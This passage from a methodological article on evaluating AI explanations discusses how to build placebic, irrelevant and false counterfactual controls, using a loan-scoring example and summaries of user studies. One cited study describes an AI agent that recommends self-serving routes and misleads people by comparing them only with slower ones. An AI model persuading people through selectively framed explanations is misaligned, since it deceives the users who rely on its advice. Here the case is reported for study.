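People given informative explanations did significantly better than people given placebic ones in both the chess and pension tests, but the comparison with no explanation was less clear. In chess, the informative and no-explanation groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the pension study, the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the no-explanation group, but its error in years was not significantly lower. During chess practice, people given placebic explanations scored significantly higher than people given none, but they scored slightly lower in the test.

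For chess, satisfaction did not clearly differ between informative and placebic explanations. This is weak evidence that people liked them equally, because only about 30 people per group answered and a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The chess scores also need some caution, because the researchers dropped test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. This removed 44% of the attempts and left 70 people.

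The pension study has better evidence on satisfaction. With 63 people per group, the researchers could show that satisfaction with the AI agent differed between groups by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. But only one of the three statements used to measure satisfaction was about the agent's explanations. The other two were about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it. On a separate scale for how much the explanations had helped, the study could not show either that the groups differed or that they were closely matched.

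The placebic and informative explanations in these studies were all true, or the researchers intended them to be. For example, the move was the best one and did fork the king and rook. The better test scores therefore show that information helped people learn, but not whether people would have noticed if the AI had described a fork that wasn't there.

### Irrelevant and random explanations

An irrelevant explanation gives a reason that has nothing to do with the decision. Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021), in *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, tested explanations from an imaginary calendar assistant that advised a user called Alice on which of two meetings to attend. They wanted people to rate the explanations, so the control group needed some to rate. It read reasons based on things like the weather or the time of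 year, such as "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring."

A hundred people each judged four pairs of meetings. One group read reasons based on facts about the situation, such as a colleague needing Alice's help. Another read reasons based on the situation's psychological character, such as one meeting involving a stronger sense of duty. Among people who agreed with the assistant's choice, around 70% found either kind satisfying, complete and likely to convince Alice. People strongly disliked the irrelevant reasons, and the difference was significant on every question.

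This shows that people don't give good ratings to just any sentence with "because" in it. But "because it is spring" is a very weak comparison. People rated both serious kinds of explanation much higher, with no significant difference between the two. When Kola and colleagues showed another 190 people both kinds side by side, preferences depended on the situation. People tended to prefer the psychological reasons when one meeting involved more duty, and the factual ones when the psychological reason was negative. Comparing against the irrelevant control couldn't reveal those differences. It also can't show whether people would reject a reason that sounded sensible but had played no part in the assistant's choice.

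Whether people agreed with the decision also affected how convincing they found the explanation. Participants chose a meeting for Alice before seeing the assistant's advice, and in about a quarter of cases they disagreed with the advice. In those cases, they found 40% of the psychological explanations and 22% of the factual ones convincing. A researcher who doesn't ask for people's own opinion first could mistake disagreement with a decision for dislike of its explanation.

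Irrelevance can be much harder to spot in pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, leaves of two plant families, and two kinds of fox. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without highlights. A separate group saw each method's highlights, and a baseline group saw none. Another group saw a "bottom-up saliency map", which highlights whatever stands out visually in the image and is computed without using the classifier.

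Colin and colleagues included the map to control for the extra attention that any highlights might prompt. They scored each condition by dividing its accuracy by the baseline group's accuracy, so a score of 1 means no improvement.

| Task | Saliency map that ignored the classifier | Six real methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Foxes | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

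On the huskies and wolves, the best method raised accuracy by about a third, while the uninformative map didn't help. This is good evidence that the gain came from the information in the highlights. On the foxes, none of the real methods beat the baseline, and some scored higher than the uninformative map while others scored lower.

The researchers suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the map lowered people's accuracy. The evidence is weak because each group had about 30 people, the drops were only five or six percent, and on the leaves, accuracy with the map was slightly above the baseline.

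They call the map both "non-informative" and "wrong", and both descriptions are reasonable. Participants usually take a highlight to mean that the classifier relied on that part of the image, so a highlight drawn without using the classifier can mislead them. A placebic sentence such as "this move is the most advantageous" does not have this problem. Researchers who use random highlights, random feature weights or similar controls should therefore expect them to mislead participants to some extent, as a false explanation would. They should also measure how wrong these controls are, because some random highlights will happen to mark a part of the image that the classifier did rely on.

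### True explanations with an unhelpful foil

An explanation can be true, relevant and specific but still answer a question nobody has. Researchers can create such an explanation for a control condition by changing only the foil.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. According to the contrastive explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. Resistance training is the foil because a model of ordinary people's choices predicted that many would pick it. In the control version, the computer drew the foil at random from the other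 exercises.

Participants completed five tasks without help, 14 with the AI and then five more without help. The researchers measured learning by the share of correct answers in the last five, adjusted for how well people had done in the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Recommendation and reasons for it, without a foil | 39% |
| Recommendation and contrast with a random foil | 41% |
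| Recommendation and contrast with the foil people were likely to choose | 47% |

A fifth group, which chose an exercise before seeing a contrast with its own choice, reached 43%. People learned significantly more with the predicted foil than with no foil. The difference between the predicted and random foils was suggestive but not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). These two groups did not differ in how competent, independent or connected to the AI they felt. A study that measured only these ratings would have found no sign that the choice of foil mattered.

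The researchers think the random foil did fairly well because it was rarely absurd. Any exercise on the list would meet some of a character's needs. If an AI were recommending a medical treatment, a random alternative might be for a different disease, and participants could dismiss it at once. So the strength of this control depends on the available options, and researchers should look through the random foils before assuming they are bad.

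Researchers should also check that changing the foil doesn't make something else false. In the exercise study, the predicted foil appeared under the heading "Many people's choice", and the random version used the same layout. If that version kept the heading, participants sometimes read that many people would choose an exercise that few would. The comparison between the two exercises could still be accurate, but the control would then differ from the main version in truthfulness as well as usefulness.

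Solomon and colleagues used a similar control in their game. One group watched the old and new agents on a randomly chosen board, another on the board where the agents' scores differed most, and a third on the board where the participant had just given corrections. All three demonstrations showed what the agents really did. Average satisfaction was 4.61 for the random board, 4.90 for the board with the largest score difference and 4.98 for the familiar board, and these differences were not significant. But people who saw the board with the largest score difference were significantly better than either of the other groups at telling which agent was better across a wide range of boards. When the new agent was worse, they judged correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for people who saw the familiar board.

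These studies are about choosing a good comparison or example, so a random one is the right control. They can't show whether people notice false explanations, because nothing in the comparison was meant to be false. A random control is also hard to build for a model with only one possible foil, such as the lender's, because researchers would have to vary the person they compare the applicant with.

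### False explanations

A false counterfactual, such as the one about £20,000 in savings, can match a true one in nearly everything but accuracy, so participants can't reject it for being empty or irrelevant. It is therefore the right control for a claim about accuracy, but it is also more likely than the other controls to score the same as the explanation being tested.

Suppose participants choose between the true counterfactual and a placebic one, "With a high enough score you would have been approved", and 80% pick the true one. When the alternative is the false counterfactual instead, 51% pick the true one. The participants wanted specific information, but there is no sign that they could tell whether it was correct, or that they cared. Researchers who used only the placebic control would have had only the 80% figure and might have concluded that people appreciate accurate explanations.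 If the second figure were 70% in a large enough study, the researchers could say that people responded to accuracy as well.

Participants might also show the opposite pattern, preferring the true counterfactual to the false one but liking the placebic one as much as the true one. This could happen if they had learned enough about the lender to recognise the error but didn't find the true explanation helpful, perhaps because nobody can undo a missed payment. A study with only the false control would then make the true explanation look more valuable than it is.

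### When to use two controls

Researchers need two controls when a result against only one would have two likely explanations. Colin and colleagues, for instance, used a group without highlights and a group with uninformative ones to separate the effect of information from that of attention. To claim that people prefer a counterfactual because it is both informative and accurate, researchers need a placebic control and a false one.

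Adding a control requires more participants in some designs than in others. When each participant sees only one condition, every control needs its own group. Buçinca and colleagues calculated that they needed 548 people to detect a small effect with five groups, and recruited 800 because they expected to exclude some. In a forced-choice study, the same person can compare the true counterfactual with a placebic one for some decisions and with a false one for others, so a second control may add only a few minutes. If a study has room for only one control and its claim is about accuracy, the control should be a false counterfactual.

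| What the researchers want to claim | Main control | When to add a second |
|---|---|---|
| People perform better with the explanation than without it | No explanation, with the task otherwise unchanged | Add an uninformative explanation if extra attention or reading time could account for the gain. |
| The explanation's content increases trust, satisfaction or learning | Placebic explanation of similar length | Add a false explanation if the claim is that accurate content has this effect. |
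| The explanation highlights the right parts of the input | Random or model-independent highlights | Add a group without highlights to find out whether the control itself does harm. |
| The method chooses a helpful foil or example | The same kind of explanation with a random foil or example | Add a version without a foil or example if random ones might be helpful too. |
| People reject reasons that have nothing to do with the decision | Irrelevant explanation | Add a false but relevant explanation before claiming that people can recognise the model's real reasons. |
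| People prefer the explanation partly because it is accurate | False explanation matched in length, wording and topic | Add a placebic explanation if the claim is also that people find it informative, or no explanation if it is also that they benefit from it. |

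## How to make a counterfactual explanation false

Researchers can make a counterfactual explanation false by altering the feature it names, the new value of that feature, the output that supposedly follows, or the case it is paired with. The choice matters because people notice some errors far more easily than others.

The examples here use the same refused applicant, who has an income of £30,000, one missed payment, £10,000 in savings and a score of 4. To cover every alteration, they also assume that the lender asks how long applicants have lived at their address, though the model does not use the answer, and that anyone who scores at least 8 gets a lower interest rate.

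| Alteration | What the applicant reads | What the model does after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Change too small | "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved." | Scores 5 and refuses |
| Feature that doesn't matter | "With five years at your address you would have been approved." | Still scores 4 and refuses |
| Wrong direction | "With two missed payments you would have been approved." | Scores 1 and refuses |
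| Wrong output | "With no missed payment you would have been approved at the lower rate." | Scores 7 and approves at the standard rate |
| Wrong foil | "With no missed payment you would have been approved at the standard rate." (The applicant had asked about the lower rate.) | Scores 7 and approves at the standard rate |
| Explanation from another case | "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved." (This is true of someone else.) | Scores 5 and refuses |

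### Altering the size, feature or direction of the change

Making the change too small, as with savings of £20,000 instead of £30,000, leaves the rest of the explanation almost unchanged. Participants can recognise the false explanation only if they know roughly where the lender's threshold is, so a preference for the true explanation would be good evidence that they had learned something quite precise about the model.

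The remaining difference is that the false version always requires less of the applicant. Some participants will prefer it for that reason, and others will find the larger sum more believable. Researchers can measure these preferences by adding pairs in which both statements are true, such as savings of £30,000 and savings of £40,000. If participants favour the larger sum just as strongly in those pairs, they are responding to the amount.

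Some methods for generating true counterfactuals also produce this kind of false one along the way. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) studied a simulated app that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. A procedure picked a person at random and changed one feature in steps, such as one unit of alcohol or 15 minutes of drinking time, until the app's answer flipped. The result went into a fixed template, giving explanations such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units rather than four. Stopping one step before the flip would give a false counterfactual in the same template. This only works when the flip takes at least two steps, which rules out features with only two values, such as a full or empty stomach.

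Researchers can make a counterfactual explanation false by naming a feature the model doesn't use, which keeps the form of the sentence but changes its topic. How easily participants spot the falsehood depends on the feature. Hardly anyone would believe that applying for a loan in spring makes a difference, but many would believe that five years at the same address does. If participants prefer the accurate counterfactual, they may have learned which features the model uses, though not necessarily how much each one counts, or they may have already believed that lenders ignore addresses. With a simulated lender, researchers can test which is the case by showing half the participants a second model that uses the address and ignores savings. For that half, the explanation about the address is true and the one about savings is false.

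The truthful counterpart of this control is "Even with five years at your address you would have been refused", which researchers call an alterfactual explanation. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested alterfactuals for an image classifier with 131 people in four groups. Those who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than those who saw counterfactuals or no explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they understood which features mattered. People can apparently use information about what a model ignores without being able to report it, so a questionnaire about features may be a poor test of whether they could recognise this kind of false statement.

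Changing the right feature in the wrong direction keeps the explanation on the same topic and often keeps the size of the change, but participants can usually tell from common sense that it is false. Nearly all attentive participants would reject "With two missed payments you would have been approved" without knowing anything about the model, because they know lenders don't reward missed payments. This kind of false explanation is therefore better as an attention check than as a test of whether the study can detect inaccuracy.

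Reversing the direction of a change is more useful when the true direction isn't obvious, as with the length of a loan or the number of credit cards someone holds. It is more useful still when the model behaves oddly. If a lender's model had learned to penalise savings, the true counterfactual would sound wrong and the false one sensible, so participants who preferred the true one would almost certainly be relying on what they had seen the model do. However, a counterfactual can suggest a strange change and still be true. Domnich and colleagues included changes such as lowering a person's level of education because they wanted some scenarios to be infeasible, but a model could approve someone with less schooling.

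### Altering the output or the foil

Researchers can also keep the change to the input from an accurate explanation and state the wrong output for it. This works best with three or more possible outputs. For example, "With no missed payment you would have been approved at the lower rate" differs from the accurate version only in the rate, which should be "the standard rate". Participants who prefer the accurate version may know what the model would do with the altered application. The false version is also more attractive because the rate is lower, so some items should instead understate what the applicant would get.

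If the system has only two outputs, the false version has to be "With no missed payment you would still have been refused". This gives the applicant bad news and no way forward, and people may dislike it for that alone. *For Better or Worse* (2023) studied how a counterfactual's direction affects behaviour by assigning 161 people playing an online game to upward counterfactuals (which describe a better result), downward ones (which describe a worse result), a mixture of both, or none. Domnich and colleagues cite this work as showing that direction influences how people perceive explanations, and they wrote all their scenarios as improvements. A false control should describe an outcome as welcome as the one in the accurate version, or the study should balance upward and downward counterfactuals overall.

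Methods that generate counterfactuals can produce false explanations unintentionally, and a common score doesn't detect them. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), who introduced iFlip in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, report how often an edit changes the label that a model gives to a text. If an edit is meant to change an article's label from "business" to "sports" but changes it to "world", it still counts as a change, even though the explanation "with this edit, the model would have labeled the article 'sports'" is false.

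An explanation with the wrong foil is harder to classify because it can still be true. If an applicant asks how to get the lower rate and reads how to get the standard rate, the answer is accurate but addresses a different question. Participants who dislike it have noticed that it is irrelevant, so, as with random foils, their choice doesn't show whether they can detect a falsehood. To make the statement false as well, researchers would have to name the lower rate as the result, which would mean altering the output.

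A badly chosen foil can still mislead people. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 participants saw maps with several routes, each labelled with its travel time, and picked one. An AI agent then recommended a route that served the agent's interests, and participants chose again. One agent defended its route by contrasting it only with slower ones. It changed people's minds more than 43% of the time, and 38% of participants picked it as the agent they would install in their car. Another agent also made a bad recommendation but ranked the routes by speed in a table, and it changed people's minds 10.7% of the time.

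The travel times were on the map throughout, so participants could have seen that the agent had left out a faster route. But Masters and colleagues measured whether people followed advice, not whether they preferred an explanation. The two agents also differed in format as well as foil, since one wrote in prose and the other used a table. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that participants will notice a wrong foil just because the missing comparison is on the screen.

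### Taking an explanation from another case

Researchers can give each true explanation to the wrong case instead of writing false ones. This requires a derangement, a permutation that leaves no item in its original place. An ordinary shuffle isn't enough, because with four or more cases about 63% of shuffles return at least one explanation to its own case.

The advantage of swapping explanations between cases is that each explanation appears twice, once with its own case and once with another. Over the whole study, the true and false explanations have exactly the same length, vocabulary and topics, so a participant who always prefers explanations about income gains no advantage. But nobody has designed the errors, so some will be obvious, and some swapped explanations will be true of their new case. Here are four refused applicants, each with a true counterfactual, and one way of swapping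 the counterfactuals.

| Applicant | Own explanation: "With ... you would have been approved" | Explanation after the swap | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income £30,000, one missed payment, savings £10,000 | no missed payment | savings of £20,000 (from B) | False: scores 5 |
| B: income £20,000, no missed payments, savings £10,000 | savings of £20,000 | an income of £40,000 (from D) | True: scores 9 |
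| C: income £25,000, no missed payments, no savings | an income of £35,000 | no missed payment (from A) | False, and obviously so: C hasn't missed any |
| D: income £30,000, two missed payments, savings £40,000 | an income of £40,000 | an income of £35,000 (from C) | False: scores 5 |

Only the explanations for A and D make good controls. C's is obviously false to anyone who reads the application, so a participant who rejects it may know nothing about the model. B's is true, so researchers who counted it as false would underestimate how well people detect errors. Suppose 20 of 100 participants can recognise a false explanation and the rest guess, so 60% choose the true one. If a quarter of the "false" explanations are actually true, everyone has to guess on those pairs, and the overall figure drops to 57.5%.

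A computer can search for a derangement in which every borrowed explanation is false and none is absurd, but one may not exist. None exists for these four applicants. B and C both score 5, so almost any improvement lifts them over the threshold. The only borrowed explanation that is false for either is the one about missed payments, and they can't both receive it. Explanations are easier to swap between cases far from the threshold.

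*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a derangement on longer explanations. A model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explained each of 60 forecasts in narratives of up to 200 words. The same two language models, rather than people, then estimated how large the forecast's error was, with no narrative, the narrative for that week or the narrative for a different week.

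| Narrative | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues found that raters' confidence rose significantly with the right narrative (p = 0.002) and not quite significantly with the wrong one (p = 0.051), while the two narratives did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.12). They conclude that the mere presence of text made raters more confident, whatever its content, but the data don't show this clearly. The effect on accuracy is even less certain. Compared with no narrative, the wrong one could have reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 40% or nearly doubled them.

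They also call the swapped narratives placebic and "content-free", but a narrative about another week does have content. Much of it will be wrong for the new week, though some may be right by chance, since two weeks in the same winter can have similar forecasts for similar reasons. The main text reports no check of which narratives were false. The control therefore mixes false, irrelevant and accidentally true statements in unknown proportions, so it can't show how the raters responded to any one kind.

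### Building and checking a matched control

For most studies, it is better to start from an accurate counterfactual and alter one element on purpose. Researchers should first run the model on the original counterfactual to check that it is accurate, because a generating method's output may already be false. In Wang and colleagues' tests on news articles, edits by three earlier methods changed the model's label 16% to 64% of the time, depending on the method and the language model behind it. Edits by iFlip changed the label 73% to 98% of the time.

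If researchers used those failures directly as controls, participants could prefer the successful explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A method probably fails more often on difficult cases, and its failed edits may be clumsier than its successful ones. Researchers can instead use the failures to identify errors that real methods make, then reproduce those errors in matched pairs.

The true and false explanations should share a template, so that they have the same length and wording. They should also change the same number of features, because an explanation with two changes looks more thorough than one with a single change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines for measuring the quality of counterfactuals beyond checking their validity. Researchers therefore have to decide which other qualities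 to hold constant.

The size of the change is a particular problem because equal distances can feel very different. Many people would find it much easier to achieve one of two changes, £10,000 more in savings or £10,000 more in income, than the other. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* asked people which of two changes they would be more willing to make to get a loan. A new measure based on users' preferences predicted their choice 84% of the time, which the researchers describe as a 34% improvement over existing measures such as proximity. If participants are likely to judge changes by effort, researchers should have a few outsiders rate the effort of each change before the study, then match the versions on those ratings as well as on distance.

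A true and a false counterfactual explanation for the same applicant must differ in at least one of the feature, the new value and the output they name. Researchers can balance these differences over several applicants by finding cases in which the same two sentences appear again, but the one that was true is now false and vice versa.

| Applicant | "With an income of £40,000 you would have been approved." | "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved." |
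|---|---|---|
| Income £30,000, one missed payment, savings £10,000 | True: scores 6 | False: scores 5 |
| Income £35,000, one missed payment, no savings | False: scores 5 | True: scores 6 |

Both applicants start with a score of 4, and the false statements miss by the same margin. A participant who always chooses the statement about income is right about one applicant and wrong about the other, so this preference can't raise accuracy above 50%. To do better, participants have to consider how the model would treat each applicant.

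Even in this design, the two changes are equally large only for the applicant with £10,000 in savings. For the other applicant, the true change is £20,000 and the false one is £5,000. No choice of applicants can fix this, because the model gives income twice the weight of savings. Whenever a rise in savings would win approval, an equal rise in income would too. Researchers would need other pairs in which the true change is the smaller one.

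Next, they should run the model on the altered input and confirm that it doesn't produce the claimed output. They should use the values exactly as participants will read them, because rounding can change whether a statement is true. Savings of £26,000 would leave our applicant at 5.6 points, but rounding the sum up to £30,000 in the text would make the "false" statement true. They should also decide how to handle connected features. If a model used both income and the ratio of the loan to income, for example, the statement's truth could depend on whether raising the income also changes the ratio.

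Explanations in free text need an extra step, because there is no altered value to feed to the model. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict whether one statement follows from another statement or a picture. They turned each explanation into a new input and worked out what the model should output if the explanation were right. For example, if the statement is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new statement is "The animal is barking at the girl." If the model predicted that the original statement follows, it should predict the same for the new one; otherwise, the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour.

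A language model rewrote the inputs, and its versions only partly matched those that people wrote, so a researcher who uses this method to verify controls should read the rewritten inputs. Sia and colleagues also made poor explanations on purpose by withholding some of the input from the system that generated them. These explanations are realistic, but a researcher would need to check each one, because a system given only half the input can still produce a correct explanation.

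A single run is also not enough for models that give different answers to the same input, as chatbots usually do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by setting thresholds. Its system finds odd behaviour by a language model, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. After the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

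Karvonen and colleagues use such experiments to construct claims that a given edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, false if it was at most 15, and neither if it was in between. The parameter claim is true because the rate fell by 83 points. The gap between the thresholds is sensible because, with 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, chance alone can move the measured difference by up to about 25 points in either direction. Without the gap, many claims near the 30-point line would be mislabelled.

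One study has a good way to find false claims that sound true. An AI investigator proposes several explanations for a behaviour and tests them all, and those that fail become the false claims. They are plausible because the investigator considered them worth testing. Further filters remove edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift with any small rewording. AI agents, not people, estimated the probability that each claim was true, so the study doesn't show how people would respond. But researchers could adapt the method for human studies by asking a few people to guess what would have changed a decision and keeping the guesses that turn out to be wrong.

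Finally, people from outside the study should compare the two versions without seeing any other decisions by the model. The researchers can ask them which version is clearer, which is better written and which is more believable. If they favour the accurate one, people can spot the false one without knowing how the model behaves, and the pair needs rewriting. About 100 outsiders would be enough to estimate the split for one pair to within 10 percentage points.

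In some pairs, the accurate explanation will remain more believable even after rewriting. The outsiders' answers can then serve as the baseline. If 58% of them choose the accurate explanation without any information about the lender, and 70% of participants choose it after seeing the lender's other decisions, the information accounts for about 12 percentage points. Comparing the 70% with an even split would overstate the effect as 20 points.

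### How other researchers have made bad explanations

Earlier user studies of counterfactuals mostly compared them with no explanation or with another type of explanation, according to a review by Delaney and colleagues. Studies that use a deliberately false counterfactual as a named control seem to be rare, if any have been published. Some researchers rule out false explanations, as in *From Facts to Foils*, where interviewers reminded participants before each scene that all the explanations were factually correct. This reminder suits a study of which type of explanation people like, but it leaves participants with no reason to look for errors, so a study with an inaccurate control can't include it.

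Domnich and colleagues built 30 scenarios from the output of real methods on standard datasets, then deliberately altered some of them to cover a wider range of quality. Some scenarios had a pay rise of €1,000 and others €10,000, some had values unlike anything in the data, and some changed features that people normally expect to move together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reuses people's ratings of these scenarios to study what makes them satisfied with an explanation. The alterations were meant to vary qualities such as feasibility and consistency, but a smaller pay rise can also stop the output from flipping. Researchers who edit counterfactuals in this way should therefore run the model again, even if they aren't studying accuracy.

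In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) tested whether houses produced by their new counterfactual method seemed real, and used randomly generated houses as bad examples. Their model sorted German houses into eight price ranges, and a counterfactual was an altered house that the model put into a different range. Forty-six students each rated ten houses from 0 to 3. Some houses came from the new method, some from an adapted version of Wachter and colleagues' method, and some from actual listings. For the rest, the researchers drew each value separately from the data, so the number of rooms had no connection with the floor area.

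| Source of the house | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Adapted older method | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Actual listings | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Values drawn separately | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Participants rated the fakes significantly lower than the houses from either method, so the students could detect an unrealistic house. The table also shows the range between the ratings of the actual listings, which served as a ceiling, and those of the fakes, which served as a floor. But the fakes came with no claim about the model that could be true or false. Later in the survey, participants judged whether an altered house explained the difference in price, but the researchers used only houses from the two methods, both of which search for houses that change the model's output. The survey therefore tested whether people notice unrealistic houses, but not whether they would notice a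 false explanation of a price.

*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) also used random material as a control, in a study of a model that answers questions about pictures. Some participants saw altered pictures and how the model's answer changed, while a control group saw random pairs of pictures and questions. Everyone then predicted whether the model would answer correctly for a new picture. The random pairs control for the benefit of seeing more examples. They are closer to an irrelevant explanation than to a false one, because a random pair can show the model's real answer to an unrelated question.

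Another option is to use a flawed model and keep the explanations accurate. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to identify which AI agent was flawed. They succeeded significantly more often after seeing counterfactual explanations, either from the new method or from a simpler one that looked up similar situations. As with an inaccurate control, the researchers knew the right answer, but it was about the agent rather than the explanation. The result is evidence that counterfactuals can help people find a fault in a system, but it doesn't show whether those people would notice an inaccurate counterfactual.

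The closest precedent may be the "bogus explanations" in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues. These were meant to be plausible but to have little to do with how the AI reached its answer. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction, and tended to go with their own intuition. Spillner and colleagues compared the bogus explanations with no explanation. Adding a group with faithful explanations of the same length and style would have tested whether accuracy makes a difference.

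## Whether participants can tell the false explanation from a true one

Someone who sees only a loan application and a counterfactual explanation can't know whether the explanation is true. Suppose participants read about the refused applicant (income £30,000, one missed payment, savings £10,000) and choose between "With an income of £40,000 you would have been approved", which is true, and "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved", which is false. Another lender that gives savings more weight than income could have refused the same person, and the savings explanation could then be the true one.

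| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + savings | income − 3 × missed payments + 2 × savings |
| Approves at | 6 | 4 |
| Applicant's score now | 4: refuse | 2: refuse |
| With an income of £40,000 | 6: approve | 3: refuse |
| With savings of £20,000 | 5: refuse | 4: approve |

Participants would see the same page for either lender. If 65% of them pick the statement about income, 65% would be right about the first lender, but only 35% would be right about the second. Their choices therefore measure how plausible each statement sounds. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, which includes a refused-loan scenario, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) likewise hypothesise that people value a short explanation according to how well it fits what they already believed.

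In some pairs, participants can work out which explanation is true without knowing anything about the model. Suppose one explanation is that savings of £20,000 would have been enough for approval, and the other is that £30,000 would have been. Participants who know that exactly one is true can pick £30,000, because if £20,000 were enough, £30,000 would be too, unless the lender penalises higher savings.

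### What people judge when they can't check

How plausible an explanation is may have very little to do with how accurate it is. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had two language models answer general-knowledge questions and explain their answers. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled people about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

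Chen and colleagues generated ten follow-up questions of this kind for each explanation. They defined an explanation's precision as the share of usable follow-ups on which the model's answer matched what a reader would infer. Precision averaged about 80%. People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and plausibility correlated with precision at only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how it was calculated. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings weren't just noise. But only about six in ten follow-ups were usable, which makes each precision score rough and pulls the correlation towards zero. The real relationship may be a little stronger, but there is no sign of a close one.

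People sometimes trust a suggestion less when its explanation is false, even though they can't check the explanation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. Some of the AI's suggestions came with an ordinary explanation, and others with one that the researchers had told the language model to make false. When people ranked the suggestions side by side, they trusted those with false explanations less. When they rated suggestions one at a time, average trust was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

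The ranking in Sharma and colleagues' study probably arose because a language model writes less convincingly when told to invent a false reason. The researchers suggest instead that people can spot a misleading reply when they have something to compare it with, but the participants knew nothing about how the model had chosen its headlines, and the researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations were true. The study is better evidence that side-by-side comparison reveals differences that separate ratings miss, which supports using a forced choice.

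Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose participants who would struggle to check an AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

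| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

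In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides did. The paper concludes that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference, and that one-sided explanations and full reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The figures don't support so sharp a contrast. Gaps of several points could also be chance, because there were only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group.

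In the same study, participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. But a different language model wrote the one-sided explanations after the AI had answered, so they were not a record of how it reached its answer. The full reasoning may not have been an accurate record either, but the AI had at least produced it on the way to its answer.

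Explanations can also make people feel that they know more about a model than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Hong and Roth (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Participants' confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that they had enough information to judge.

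### Ways to let participants check

The most direct solution is to show participants the lender's formula. They can then calculate that savings of £20,000 would give a score of 5, which is too low. A preference for the true statement would show that people can and will do the arithmetic, and that they prefer a true explanation to a false one. But real applicants don't have the formula, and anyone who does hardly needs the explanation. This version is most useful for setting an upper limit, because it shows how often people choose the true statement when they have all the information they need to recognise it.

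Showing participants the lender's past decisions gives them information closer to what a real user might have. But the decisions have to be relevant, and many won't be. Here are three past applicants and what each of the two lenders would have done.

| Past applicant | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
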